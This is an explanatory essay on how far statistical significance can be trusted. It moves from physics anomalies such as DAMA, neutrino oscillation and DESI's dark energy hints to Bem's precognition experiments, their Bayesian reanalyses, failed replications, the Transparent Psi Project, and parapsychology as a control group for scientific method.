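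Few physicists believe DAMA has detected dark matter. Other experiments that should have detected it found nothing, but most of them used different materials, so dark matter could still explain DAMA's signal if it interacts unusually strongly with sodium or iodine. Two newer experiments, COSINE-100 in South Korea and ANAIS in Spain, largely avoided this objection by using sodium iodide, as DAMA did. Neither has detected DAMA's yearly cycle, and by 2025 each had reported a disagreement with DAMA of more than 3σ.

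Hooper argues that DAMA's signal is too statistically significant to be chance and that the other experiments nearly rule out dark matter, which leaves an unknown systematic problem or a mistake in the measurement. This is probably right, but many things change with the seasons, and no one has established which of them causes the signal.

### An anomaly that survived

In the late 1960s physicists began counting neutrinos from the Sun and found only about a third as many as they expected. The experiment and the theory of the Sun were both essentially right, though for decades many physicists suspected one or the other. Neutrinos come in three types and change from one to another as they travel, and the early detector could register only one type.

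Two later experiments made the case convincing. In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan found that about half of the muon neutrinos coming up through the Earth were missing, while those from overhead, which travel a much shorter distance, arrived in roughly the expected numbers. The difference was more than 6σ. In 2002 a Canadian experiment, SNO, counted all three types of neutrino from the Sun and found that the total matched the theory.

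These results came from different neutrino sources and detectors, so no single fault could explain them all. The number of missing neutrinos also varied with distance as expected if neutrinos change type. Hooper argues that such a pattern is more convincing than one number that disagrees with a prediction, because a background signal or a mistake would have to reproduce the whole pattern.

### Hints of changing dark energy

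Physicists don't yet know what will become of a result from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies to measure how the universe has expanded. The expansion is speeding up, and the usual explanation is a dark energy whose density never changes. In March 2025 the DESI team combined its map with measurements of the oldest light and of exploding stars called supernovae. A dark energy that changes over time fitted the combined data better than a constant one, by 2.8σ, 3.8σ or 4.2σ depending on which of three supernova catalogues the team used.

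Later in 2025, the team that compiled the supernova catalogue behind the 4.2σ figure recalibrated it, which lowered the figure to about 3.2σ. DESI's map and the oldest light had given 3.1σ without supernovae, so the evidence doesn't come only from them. But if the highest figures depend on how physicists calibrate the brightness of supernovae, a larger map of galaxies won't settle the matter without an independent check of the supernova results.

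### Whether more sigma means a safer claim

| Claim | Highest significance | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs hints, 2011 | about 3σ | Confirmed | Real, and expected |
| R(K) | 3.1σ | Disappeared | Overlooked background |
| 750 GeV bump | 3.9σ (local) | Disappeared | Chance, with many searches |
| Changing dark energy | 4.2σ | Open | Unknown |
| Θ⁺ pentaquark | 4σ to 5σ | Refuted | Background, choice of data and chance |
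| Muon's magnetism | 5.8σ with the 2020 prediction | Gap closed by a new prediction | Probably one term in the theory |
| BICEP2 | about 6σ | Reinterpreted | Dust |
| Faster-than-light neutrinos | 6σ | Refuted | Loose fibre |
| Neutrinos changing type | more than 6σ | Confirmed | Real |
| W boson mass (CDF) | 7σ | Contradicted | Unknown |
| DAMA | more than 12σ | Contradicted | Unknown |

These cases are famous and show different ways for a claim to go wrong. They are not a random sample, so the proportion that failed can't be used to estimate how often anomalies fail in general. Dorigo chose his 14 claims in a similar way.

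In these cases, the number of sigma is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Other experiments contradict the two claims with the highest sigma in the table, while the claim with the lowest is the Higgs boson. In Dorigo's tally, four of the eight claims at 5σ or more were true, compared with two of the six below 5σ.

When a claim fails, the number of sigma helps show why. None of the failures above 5σ in the table is plausibly due to chance. Below 5σ, chance is a serious possibility, but so is a background error, as R(K) shows. Physicists who see 4σ should therefore collect more data and check the background, while those who see 7σ should spend nearly all their effort looking for a mistake.

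The kind of error seems to matter more, although physicists usually learn what it was only afterwards. They can ask beforehand whether the claim depends on a single calibration, background estimate or theoretical input that nobody has checked independently. OPERA, BICEP2 and the muon anomaly all had such a weak point, unlike the evidence that neutrinos change type.

*Anomalies in Particle Physics* (2023) uses a similar test to decide which anomalies deserve attention. It requires a global significance of at least 3σ, support from more than one experiment or type of measurement, and a sound theory that doesn't conflict with other results. The third requirement would have counted heavily against OPERA's neutrinos, and the second against DAMA. The Θ⁺ would have easily met the second because ten experiments supported it, and the test counts only how many experiments agree, not whether they could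 share a mistake.

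## Bem's precognition experiments and the Bayesian reanalyses

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), published in the same year as OPERA's announcement, reported nine experiments in which people seemed to respond to events that had not happened yet. Eight of the nine were statistically significant, and the combined result was 6.66σ, slightly higher than OPERA's. Few psychologists were ready to believe such a claim. Bem acknowledged this, citing a 1979 survey in which 34% of psychologists called such phenomena impossible, compared with 2% of other professors.

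Critics reanalysed Bem's results with Bayes factors and found almost no evidence for precognition. Bem and two statisticians then ran the Bayesian analysis with a different effect-size prior and found overwhelming evidence for it.

### Psychological effects run backwards

Bem started from well-known psychological effects and reversed the order of events. Practising a list of words, for example, helps people remember them. In Experiment 8, people saw 48 words, typed as many as they could remember, and only then practised 24 of them, which a computer picked at random. They had remembered slightly more of the words they were about to practise than of the other 24. For someone who remembered 18 words, the average difference was about 0.7 of a word.

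The nine experiments involved 1,050 Cornell undergraduates:

| Experiment | People | What Bem predicted | p-value (one-sided) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | People can guess where an erotic picture will appear | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 150 | People prefer the image that will spare them an unpleasant picture | 0.009 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 100 | People judge a picture faster if a word with a matching mood will follow it | 0.007 | 0.26 |
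| 4 | 100 | The same, with words chosen to suit each picture | 0.014 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 100 | People prefer the unpleasant picture that will later flash repeatedly | 0.014 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 150 | The same, and the reverse for erotic pictures | 0.037 and 0.039 | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| 7 | 200 | People like a picture less if they will later see it too often | 0.096 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 100 | People remember more of the words they will later practise | 0.029 | 0.19 |
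| 9 | 50 | The same, with an extra practice exercise | 0.002 | 0.42 |

In Experiment 1, each participant saw two curtains on a computer screen and clicked on the one that seemed to hide a picture. The computer chose the picture and its side only after the click. Each person made 36 guesses, of which 12 or 18 involved erotic pictures. Participants were right on 53.1% of the erotic trials on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They made 1,560 such guesses, so the effect amounts to fewer than 50 extra correct guesses.

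Bem reports the result as t(99) = 2.51. The t statistic is the average excess over chance divided by its standard error, and 99 is one less than the number of participants. With 100 participants, a t value can be read almost as a number of sigma. The effect size d is the excess divided by the standard deviation of the individual scores, here 3.1 percentage points divided by about 12.4, or 0.25.

A flawed random number generator could produce a false result if its patterns matched people's guessing habits. That flaw should have raised the scores for all the pictures, but participants were right only 49.8% of the time on the non-erotic ones. Bem also replaced people's guesses with ones from random number generators, which were right between 49.5% and 50.4% of the time. These are good checks on the equipment, though they can't detect a problem in how a researcher chooses what to analyse.

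None of the nine experiments reached 3σ by itself. In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson combined them with a standard method, adding the sigma values and dividing by the square root of the number of experiments. Nine results averaging about 2.2σ therefore give 6.66σ, which would count as a discovery under the five-sigma rule. Chance alone would produce a combined result at least that high about once in 75 billion tries.

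### Exploration presented as confirmation

Wagenmakers and colleagues doubted that Bem had fixed his hypotheses before he saw the data. In a textbook chapter on writing articles, Bem had advised psychologists to examine their data from every angle and "Go on a fishing expedition for something—anything—interesting". Wagenmakers and colleagues accept such exploration if the researcher reports it as exploration and tests any findings on new data. Testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it introduces the look-elsewhere effect, which nobody can correct for without knowing how many patterns the researcher looked for.

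They point out that Experiment 1 used erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones gave a positive result. If the positive pictures had done so instead, Bem might have given a different explanation. Correcting for five kinds of picture raises the one-sided p-value from 0.007 (which Bem rounds to 0.01) to 0.034. If a score well below chance would also have counted as precognition, the corrected figure is 0.07. Bem says his main hypothesis was about the erotic pictures, in which case the result needs no correction. But he used one mix of pictures in 40 sessions and a different mix in the other 60, and without a dated plan readers can't check which decisions he made before seeing the data.

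Bem tested one of his exploratory findings on new people, and it mostly failed to replicate. In Experiments 5 and 6, the computer flashed one picture of each pair 4, 6, 8 or 10 times after people had said which they preferred. Neutral pictures served as a control, but in the sessions with 10 flashes, people chose the neutral picture that would later flash 46.8% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance (two-sided p = 0.04). Bem interpreted this as boredom working backwards in time and designed Experiment 7 to test for it. With 200 people, the figure was 49.1%, which was not significantly different from chance. Bem suspects that he made a mistake by showing the pictures long enough for people to see them clearly, and notes that people who said they bored easily still showed the effect.

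Bem and colleagues object that four of the nine experiments replicated others in the series. This answers part of the criticism, since a fluke should not repeat. But Bem changed something each time. Experiment 6 had new pictures for men and added erotic ones, and Experiment 9 added a practice exercise. A replication fully protects against a false positive only if the researcher has no choices left to make about the analysis.

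### What a psychic could win at roulette

Wagenmakers and colleagues also argued that precognition had a very low prior probability. Nobody has found an organ or a brain process that could detect the future. An animal that could do so would have a great advantage, so natural selection should have made the ability common. Casinos also make money, which would be hard to explain if gamblers could foresee outcomes.

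Wagenmakers and colleagues imagined a gambler who can foresee the colour at roulette as often as Bem's participants foresaw the erotic pictures. A French wheel has 18 red numbers, 18 black ones and a zero, on which the casino wins. A gambler who is right 53.1% of the time when the ball doesn't land on zero wins 51.7% of all bets. Starting with €100 and betting €10 at a time, this gambler has a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million before going broke. Wagenmakers and colleagues put the expected profit from "a psychic's night out" at about half a million euros.

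The probability is right, but winning that much would take far longer than a night. The gambler gains only about 33 cents per bet on average, so reaching €1 million would take about 3 million bets, or almost six years without a break at one bet a minute. The argument works much better if the gambler raises the stakes after winning. Betting a thirtieth of the current total each time would typically turn €100 into €1 million in about 17,000 bets, or five weeks of eight-hour days.

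So casino profits are good evidence against a general ability of this strength. They are weaker evidence against Bem's claim in Experiment 1, where participants beat chance only on erotic pictures. Wagenmakers and colleagues admit that precognition might work in the laboratory but not in casinos, although Bem's experiments on remembering ordinary words make that difference harder to explain.

Their prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ was only an illustration, but they said how much evidence would overcome it. If an experiment like Bem's first one had 2,000 participants and found the same effect, the Bayes factor would be about 10²⁴, and even they would believe in precognition, provided the experiment was purely confirmatory and very carefully run. In practice, no experiment could be run carefully enough to justify a Bayes factor that large. As with OPERA, the chance of a hidden fault limits the Bayes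 factor, and no one could claim that a psychology experiment has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of a fault that mimics the effect.

### The default Bayesian t-test

The prior probability of precognition plays no part in the Bayes factor, so Wagenmakers and colleagues could set it aside and ask how strong Bem's evidence was by itself. Under the null hypothesis, the effect size is exactly zero. Under the alternative it could have many values, so they had to average the probability of the data over all of them:

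P(D|H₁) = ∫ P(D|δ) f(δ) dδ

Here δ is the true effect size and f(δ) is the effect-size prior. The Bayes factor is this average divided by P(D|δ = 0).

They did not feel qualified to say how large a precognition effect should be, so they used a default prior meant for any psychology experiment. It was a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve centred on zero but has much thicker tails. Half of its probability lies outside the range −1 to 1.

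Wagenmakers and colleagues applied this test to ten of Bem's results, counting Experiment 6 twice, and described the Bayes factors with labels adapted from Jeffreys. A factor between 1 and 3 in favor of either hypothesis is "anecdotal" evidence and one between 3 and 10 is "substantial". Only Experiment 9 gave substantial evidence for precognition, with a Bayes factor of 5.9. Three results gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six were anecdotal. Wagenmakers and colleagues concluded that the data did not support precognition.

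### The reply with a narrower prior

Bem and colleagues accepted the method but called the effect-size prior "wildly unrealistic". The prior gave a probability of 57% to effects of 0.8 or more in either direction, and 6% to effects above 10. Given the spread of scores in Experiment 1, an effect of 0.8 would mean guessing right about 60% of the time. They argued that if precognition were that strong, nobody would still dispute its existence. When a prior puts most of its weight on large effects, a small observed effect counts as evidence for no effect, which is how the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox arises.

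They pointed to typical effects in psychology and in earlier experiments on telepathy and precognition, most of them between about 0.2 and 0.3. They therefore chose a normal distribution centred on zero, with a 90% probability that the effect was no larger than 0.5 in either direction. Its standard deviation is about 0.30. The Bayes factors in favour of precognition then look quite different:

| Experiment | t | Default prior | Narrower prior |
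|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 2.23 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 6, unpleasant pictures | 1.80 | 0.32 | – |
| 6, erotic pictures | 1.74 | 0.29 | – |
| 6, both together | 2.41 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.92 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9 | 2.96 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine, multiplied | | 0.632 | 13,669 |

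Two of the three results that had counted substantially against precognition were the separate halves of Experiment 6. Combined, the two halves slightly favour precognition, even with the default prior.

Given the combined Bayes factor of 13,669, someone who began with even odds that precognition exists would become almost certain of it, but someone who began with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would end with odds of only about 1 to 73.

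Wagenmakers and colleagues had said that their conclusion held for a wide range of other priors. Bem and colleagues replied that these were all wide Cauchy distributions, and that one as narrow as their own normal prior would have given a combined Bayes factor of 1,964. In the blog post *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers recalls that the journal had had enough of the argument by then. He and his colleagues wrote a further rebuttal maintaining that their arguments still held, but posted it online without submitting it for publication.

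The narrower prior is the more sensible description of a small effect. But the evidence for it is questionable, because researchers who publish mainly positive results also publish effect sizes that are too large. Anyone who doubts Bem's experiments for that reason will also doubt the earlier telepathy experiments.

### How the prior changes the answer for Experiment 1

A single experiment makes it easier to see what the width of the prior does. For a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and an experiment on n people, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is roughly

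1/√(1 + nτ²) × e^((t²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²))

The fraction at the front is a penalty for spreading belief over many effect sizes, most of which are wrong. The exponential measures how much better the remaining ones fit the data. In Experiment 1, t is 2.51 and n is 100. If τ is 1, the fraction is about a tenth and the exponential is 23, so the Bayes factor is a little over 2. If τ is 0.225, the fraction is 0.41, which is a smaller penalty, and the exponential is 14, so the Bayes factor is between 5 and 6.

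Hoijtink and colleagues, in *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor*, calculated several of these values exactly:

| Effect-size prior | Bayes factor for precognition |
|---|---|
| Cauchy, scale 1 (Wagenmakers and colleagues) | 1.64 |
| Normal, τ = 1 | 2.10 |
| Normal, τ = 0.5 | 3.79 |
| Normal, τ = 0.30 (Bem and colleagues) | 4.94 |
| Normal, τ = 0.225 | 5.27 |

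A much narrower prior lowers the Bayes factor, because it gives too little weight to effects as large as the one Bem found. With τ = 0.05, the Bayes factor is about 1.7. The Bayes factor with τ = 0.225 is almost exactly the highest that any normal prior centred on zero can give.

Bem predicted the direction of the effect, and a prior that allows only effects in that direction would nearly double these figures. Even someone who had predicted the exact effect size in advance would get a Bayes factor of only a little over 20. Under any of these priors, Experiment 1 is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.01 might suggest, and Wagenmakers and colleagues were right to warn psychologists about that.

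Hoijtink and colleagues think psychologists should choose τ based on how often the resulting test is wrong. They suggest making the test as likely to favour the null hypothesis when it is true as to favour an effect when there is one. For 100 people and a true effect of 0.25, this gives τ = 0.225, and the test is right about 85% of the time in both cases. With τ = 1, it is right 97% of the time when there is no effect but only about 63% of the time when there is one.

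This is a reasonable way to set up a routine test, but someone still has to guess how large the effect would be, because the best τ is 0.125 if the true effect is 0.20 and 0.90 if it is 0.40. Equal error rates are also an odd aim when testing an extraordinary claim, since they mean accepting a 15% chance of favouring precognition when it doesn't exist. Hoijtink and colleagues warn readers not to take their higher Bayes factors as support for precognition.

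### Multiplying the experiments or pooling them

The gap between 0.632 and 13,669 comes largely from the way Bem and colleagues combined the experiments. In a typical experiment, the narrower prior gives a Bayes factor about three times as high as the default one. Multiplying nine Bayes factors raises that threefold difference to the ninth power, which is about 20,000.

Multiplying the Bayes factors from separate experiments is correct if each experiment has its own effect size, unrelated to the others. If they share one effect size, it is a mistake, because the first experiment provides a rough estimate of the effect that the analysis of later ones should use. Rouder and Morey (2011) showed this with four simulated experiments of 100 people each and a true effect size of 0.2. Multiplying the separate Bayes factors, calculated with the default prior, gave odds of about 11 to 1 against an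 effect, while pooling the data gave odds of 54 to 1 in favour.

Pooled together, Bem's nine experiments amount to one experiment with 1,046 usable participants, an average effect of 0.20 and a t of about 6.5. By the formula above, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is then in the tens of millions with τ = 1, and only about three times as high with the narrower prior of Bem and colleagues, so the choice of prior that the two sides had argued about hardly matters. Schimmack (2015), in *Why Psychologists Should Not Change The Way They Analyze Their Data*, also pooled all ten tests and found strong evidence for an effect with the default prior.

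Rouder and Morey got a much lower figure because they disagreed with Bem about which results to count. Bem's summary included the success with erotic pictures in Experiment 1 but left out the failures with other pictures, which Rouder and Morey put back. They excluded Experiments 5, 6 and 7 because Bem had not run the normal, forward version with the same pictures to find out which way the effect should go. In ordinary experiments people usually come to like a picture more after seeing it repeatedly, but Bem expected this for unpleasant pictures and the opposite for erotic ones.

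They then pooled the remaining results by type of material, using a default prior that allowed effects only in the predicted direction. The Bayes factors for erotic and neutral material were both below 4. The Bayes factor for emotional but non-erotic material was about 40, which they thought worth noticing. They remained unconvinced because precognition has no plausible mechanism and conflicts with well-supported physics and biology, and they worried about unreported studies. They pointed out that a reader who began with odds of a million to one against precognition should now put them at 25,000 to one against.

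Their choices are defensible, but they made them after seeing the data, which is what Bem's critics accuse him of doing. Their selection of experiments reduced the Bayes factor from tens of millions to about 40. Any reasonable change of prior would have changed the pooled result far less.

### Results that no prior can correct

Schimmack concludes that chance can't explain Bem's results. If there were no effect and each test had a 5% chance of success, a set of ten tests would produce nine or more significant results about once in 54 billion times. Either precognition exists or something in the way Bem produced and reported the results raised his success rate. Schimmack favours the second explanation and blames questionable research practices, meaning choices about data and analysis that make significant results more likely.

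He also thinks Wagenmakers and colleagues reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. With the default prior, an experiment on 50 to 150 people that finds an effect of 0.2 can never count as substantial evidence for it. If an honest researcher studied a real effect of that size and published every result, most of the results would come out of the default test as inconclusive or even as evidence against the effect. The test also gives no protection against a dishonest researcher, who could select results by their Bayes factors as easily as by their p-values.

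Selective reporting can produce strong apparent evidence for an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose precognition doesn't exist and a researcher reports only experiments with a one-sided p-value below 0.05. Those experiments will average about 2.1σ, close to Bem's average of 2.2σ. Nine of them combine to about 6.2σ, and if each has 100 participants, pooling them gives a Bayes factor of several million for precognition, even with τ = 1.

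Getting nine such experiments by running many and discarding the failures would take about 180 attempts and 18,000 participants, which is hardly believable. But if flexible analysis gave each experiment ten independent ways to find a significant result, 40% of experiments would succeed by chance and about 22 attempts would be enough. Real analysis choices overlap, so they would reduce the number of attempts by less than this.

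Bem disclosed some of what he left out, including extensive pilot testing, several personality measures that predicted nothing, and a small experiment with clearly visible pictures that gave chance results. He later shared his data files with Schimmack, who noticed that Experiment 5 combined two experiments of 50 people and Experiment 6 combined three sets of 91, 19 and 40. His article mentions neither combination. Combining small experiments is harmless if the researcher planned it, but it also creates an opportunity to stop collecting data when the total becomes significant.

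As with OPERA's loose fibre, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/f, where f here is the probability that a research programme like Bem's would produce such results without any precognition. None of the published Bayes factors includes f, and nobody can calculate it from the nine experiments alone. Bem himself wrote that someone with a low prior might logically believe in a hidden flaw rather than in precognition, and he kept his experiments simple partly for that reason.

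Other researchers could remove many of Bem's choices by copying a procedure he had already fixed. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, repeated the word-memory procedure of Experiments 8 and 9 in seven experiments with 3,289 people and found no effect. The average effect size across all attempts to replicate those two experiments was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

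## Replications of precognition, and parapsychology as a test of scientific method

### The first failures

A few months before Galak's team published its results, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, reported three failed attempts to repeat Experiment 9, the word-memory experiment with the extra practice exercise. They chose it because it had the largest effect size of Bem's nine experiments (0.42) and because Bem had said it should be among the easiest to replicate. Each attempt tested 50 people at a different British university, using Bem's own software and a plan registered in advance. If the effect had been as large as Bem reported, the three together would have had a 99.9% chance of detecting it. The one-sided p-values were 0.46, 0.94 and 0.61. On average, people remembered slightly fewer of the words they were about to practise than of the other words.

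Ritchie and colleagues also fixed a flaw in Bem's procedure. When a participant typed "ctt", an experimenter had to decide whether to count it as "cat", and Bem's experimenters could see whether "cat" was one of the practice words. The new teams gave these decisions to people who couldn't see which words were practice words. Bem said the corrections had barely changed his scores, so the flaw probably doesn't explain his result.

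Bem suggested to Live Science that the three psychologists, as sceptics, might have unwittingly discouraged their participants from showing psychic ability. But a computer gave the instructions, and research assistants or a student ran two of the three experiments.

Galak and colleagues tested a much larger sample, 3,289 people, but it has a different weakness. Three quarters of the participants came from a single online experiment that anyone could join, and Bem later objected that nobody had supervised them. Galak's team had anticipated part of this objection. In another online experiment, they gave 69 people the practice before the memory test, to check that people working at home paid enough attention to benefit.

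### How ninety weak experiments gave a Bayes factor of five billion

Bem and three co-authors then pooled every relevant experiment they could find in a meta-analysis first circulated in 2014 and finalized in 2016. It covered 90 experiments from 33 laboratories, including Bem's own and those of Ritchie and Galak.

| | Experiments | People | Effect size | Sigma | Bayes factor for precognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
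| All experiments | 90 | 12,406 | 0.09 | 6.3 | 5.1 billion |
| Replications by other researchers | 69 | 10,082 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 3,853 |
| Tasks needing quick responses | 61 | 7,697 | 0.11 | 7.1 | – |
| Tasks allowing time to think | 29 | 4,709 | 0.03 | 1.4 | – |

Only 17 of the 90 experiments were statistically significant by themselves, but the combined result is large because small results in the same direction add up. The method Bem had used to combine his nine experiments multiplies the average sigma by the square root of the number of experiments, which is about 9.5 for 90 experiments. An average of just 0.67σ (p = 0.25) therefore becomes about 6.3σ.

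The Bayes factor is harder to justify. No effect-size prior can give a 6.3σ result a Bayes factor above e^(Z²/2), or about 500 million, yet the published figure is ten times that. It can exceed this limit because the 6.3σ comes from a model in which the true effect can vary between experiments, while the Bayes factor comes from Rouder and Morey's method, which assumes that all the experiments share one effect size. In Bem's own analysis, real differences between experiments account for 41% of the variation in results, so the limit of 500 million is a safer figure than the published one.

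A tiny average effect is also easy to produce by accident. Suppose precognition doesn't exist, and each team can analyse its data in two independent ways and reports the better result. The reported results will average 0.56σ. With three ways, they will average 0.85σ. Real choices overlap, so a team would need more of them, but the effect can appear even if every experiment is reported. Gelman (2014), a statistician, made a similar objection to the meta-analysis. He argued that such choices multiply, and that researchers can reach a factor of a billion through reasonable decisions, without intending to cheat.

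Bem answers that replications of a fixed procedure leave researchers few choices, and that the 31 exact replications had an average effect of 0.08. In Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander questioned how exact they were, pointing to one from 2004, seven years before Bem's article. Bem had been giving out his materials since 2000, which weakens this objection. Alexander also found only seven experiments in the 2014 version that were both exact replications and peer-reviewed. Three had clearly positive effects, two clearly negative and two near zero.

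The meta-analysis includes nine checks for selective reporting, and Bem says that eight of them support the result. The ninth extrapolates from the relationship between effect size and study size to estimate what a very large, precise experiment would find. It reduces the overall effect from 0.09 to 0.01, with a range from −0.04 to 0.05. Because the checks make different assumptions about which results go missing, agreement among eight of them does little to rule out selective reporting.

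Alexander's main criticism was that these checks guard only against mistaking noise for a signal, not against a fault that the experiments share. With such a fault, more data would only strengthen the false signal, as with OPERA's loose fibre. Another 90 experiments would yield another Bayes factor in the billions, but a reader who can already predict this should not multiply the two Bayes factors together.

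### A plan that believers and sceptics both approved

In the Transparent Psi Project, researchers tried to remove as many possible faults as they could think of. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* how they repeated Bem's Experiment 1, the two-curtain experiment. This type of experiment had the largest average effect in the meta-analysis.

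The team first asked both sides to approve the plan. *The Transparent Psi Project* contacted 142 researchers who had published on the dispute, according to its supplementary materials. Twenty-nine of them, including Bem and Wagenmakers, formed a panel of 15 proponents of psi (the general term for telepathy, precognition and similar abilities) and 14 sceptics. The panel rated the plan from 0 to 9 for its methods and for its protection against questionable research practices, and the team required a median of at least 8 on both. In the first round, the median for methods was only 7. After revisions, the 23 members who took part in the second round gave medians of 8 and 9. The panel also reviewed the wording of the conclusion for each possible outcome before data collection began.

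The team would count only guesses about erotic pictures, since Bem had found an effect only for those. They could stop at five points, after 37,836, 62,388, 86,958, 111,528 or 136,080 such guesses, and only if four statistical tests all favoured the same hypothesis. Three of the tests were Bayes factors, each with a different effect-size prior, and each Bayes factor had to exceed 25. The fourth estimated a range for the true success rate. The whole range had to lie below 51% to support chance, or above 50% to support precognition.

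In 10,000 simulations in which people guessed at chance, this plan never supported precognition. When people were right 51% of the time, it supported precognition in 99.85% of simulations. It was much less reliable for smaller effects, wrongly supporting chance in 70% of simulations when the true rate was 50.2%.

The software sent the data to a public website in batches of about five participants, so nobody could delete unfavorable results unnoticed. Every experimenter had to submit a video of a practice session, and the team rejected 20 of the 47 videos, some because the experimenter had played down how much the participant's performance mattered. Outside auditors checked the software, the procedures and the data.

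### What the project found

Ten laboratories in nine countries tested 2,220 people between January 2020 and April 2022, and 2,115 of them contributed usable data. The team stopped collecting data at the first permitted point, after 37,836 guesses. Wagenmakers (2023) reports in *The Psi of Eros* that 18,876 of these were correct, 42 fewer than half. The success rate was 49.89%, compared with 53.07% in Bem's experiment. Adding Bem's 1,560 guesses brings it to 50.02%.

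All three Bayes factors favour chance:

| Assumption about the success rate if precognition exists | Bayes factor for chance |
|---|---|
| The prior Bem and colleagues proposed in 2011, limited to rates above 50% | 72 |
| Close to the rate in Bem's Experiment 1 | about 180 |
| Anything from 50% to 100%, all equally likely | about 210 |

The dispute over Bem's original data was about which of these assumptions was reasonable. Here the choice hardly matters, because even under the prior from Bem's side, the data count heavily against him. Someone who began with even odds that people can do this task would end with a probability of about 1.4%. A tiny effect is still possible because, as Wagenmakers notes, the data can't distinguish chance from an advantage of a hundredth of a percentage point.

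Several proponents said in an online discussion that they had changed their minds, which surprised Wagenmakers. Others objected, according to the article *Transparent Psi Project* in an encyclopedia of psychical research. The psychologist Patrizio Tressoldi, who had led one of the ten laboratories, argued that psi is easier to find in selected people in altered states of consciousness. The parapsychologist Dean Radin thought that very strict recording could disturb a subtle psychological effect.

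Tressoldi's point may matter for other experiments, but Bem had reported his effect in ordinary students in an ordinary state of mind. Radin's point would protect almost any claim from careful testing. It would also make the earlier positive results impossible to check, because any attempt to rule out error could be blamed for making the effect disappear.

### What a later audit found

James Kennedy, a retired data analyst who had been on the panel, examined the project after publication and found that it had not fully followed its own plan. Kekecs and colleagues published a correction in August 2023 that lists five errors, three of which Kennedy considered potentially significant. An outside website was supposed to record every change to the software as it happened, but it stored only the starting version. The server overwrote its access log every few days. The auditor who checked the software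 was not independent, because he worked at the same university as one of the participating laboratories and had published with its leader.

The other two were minor. Experimenters had restarted at least five sessions after crashes, so a few people may have appeared in the data twice. The team had also added two test accounts to its exclusion list after data collection began, which removed 19 guesses about erotic pictures.

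None of this changes the conclusion, but Kekecs and colleagues acknowledge in the correction that some of these errors would have cast doubt on a positive result. If precognition doesn't exist, duplicate participants can't raise the success rate above 50%, but someone with access to the software could. A cheat could also have hidden a real effect, for example by having a program make random guesses in place of people. The researchers say this did not happen but that they can't easily prove it.

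### Parapsychology as a control group for science

If psi does not exist, parapsychology's long record of positive experiments needs another explanation. The statistician Persi Diaconis wrote in 1991 that the field deserved serious study partly because, if its claims were wrong, it was an alarming example of how statistics can mislead.

Allan Crossman turned this into a proposal in an online essay, *Parapsychology*, that built on a remark by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A drug trial needs a placebo group because some patients recover anyway. Crossman argued that parapsychologists can serve as a similar group for science as a whole, because they run experiments and publish papers in a field where the null hypothesis is always true. Their positive results show how often publication bias, error and misused statistics can produce a finding when there is no real effect. He proposed that other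 scientists tighten their methods until parapsychologists using the same methods would rarely get positive results.

The idea can be made quantitative. Let *a* be the share of experiments that give a positive result when there is no effect, *w* the share that do so when the effect is real, and *s* the share of positive results in some other field. The proportion of real effects among those the field tests is then

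(s − a) / (w − a)

Suppose a field reports positive results in 60% of its experiments and detects 80% of real effects. If its false-positive rate, *a*, is 5%, as the usual threshold implies, about 2% of its positive results are false. But 17 of the 90 experiments in Bem's meta-analysis (19%) were significant. If *a* is actually 19%, about 10% of the field's positive results are false. This is only a rough illustration, because the 90 experiments include Bem's own and may leave out some failures.

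In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how ordinary methods can produce positive results when there is no real effect. They ran a real experiment and reported that people who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than people who listened to another piece of music (p = 0.04). They had recorded many measurements, reported only some, and kept checking the result as they added participants. They also simulated researchers who could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, control for gender and drop a condition. Having all four options raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. Simmons and Nelson also belonged to Galak's team.

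Parapsychologists have produced positive results for decades in ganzfeld experiments, which test telepathy. One person relaxes with halved table-tennis balls over the eyes and white noise in headphones, while someone in another room concentrates on a picture or video clip. The first person tries to pick it from four options, so guessing should succeed 25% of the time. In 1994 Bem and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton reported a success rate of 32% in a series of computer-controlled experiments. In 1999 Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman pooled 30 later studies and found no significant effect, but a 2010 meta-analysis by Lance Storm, Tressoldi and Lorenzo Di Risio again found evidence for telepathy.

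If telepathy doesn't exist, the ganzfeld studies show that a field can keep reporting an effect of this size for a generation without the effect being real. The studies can't settle whether telepathy exists, because sceptics and proponents disagree about which of them are good enough to count.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

A control group is useful only if its members really receive a placebo, so Crossman's comparison depends on the assumption that psi doesn't exist. In a 2018 review in *American Psychologist*, the psychologist Etzel Cardeña argued that the experiments together support psi and that fraud, poor methods and selective reporting can't easily explain the results. Arthur Reber and James Alcock replied in the same journal that psi contradicts basic principles of science, so the claims can't be true whatever the data show.

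Reber and Alcock's position would make parapsychology an ideal control group, but it amounts to a prior probability of zero, which no experiment could change. A low prior is enough for Crossman's argument, which also works if a few psi effects are real, as long as most positive results are false.

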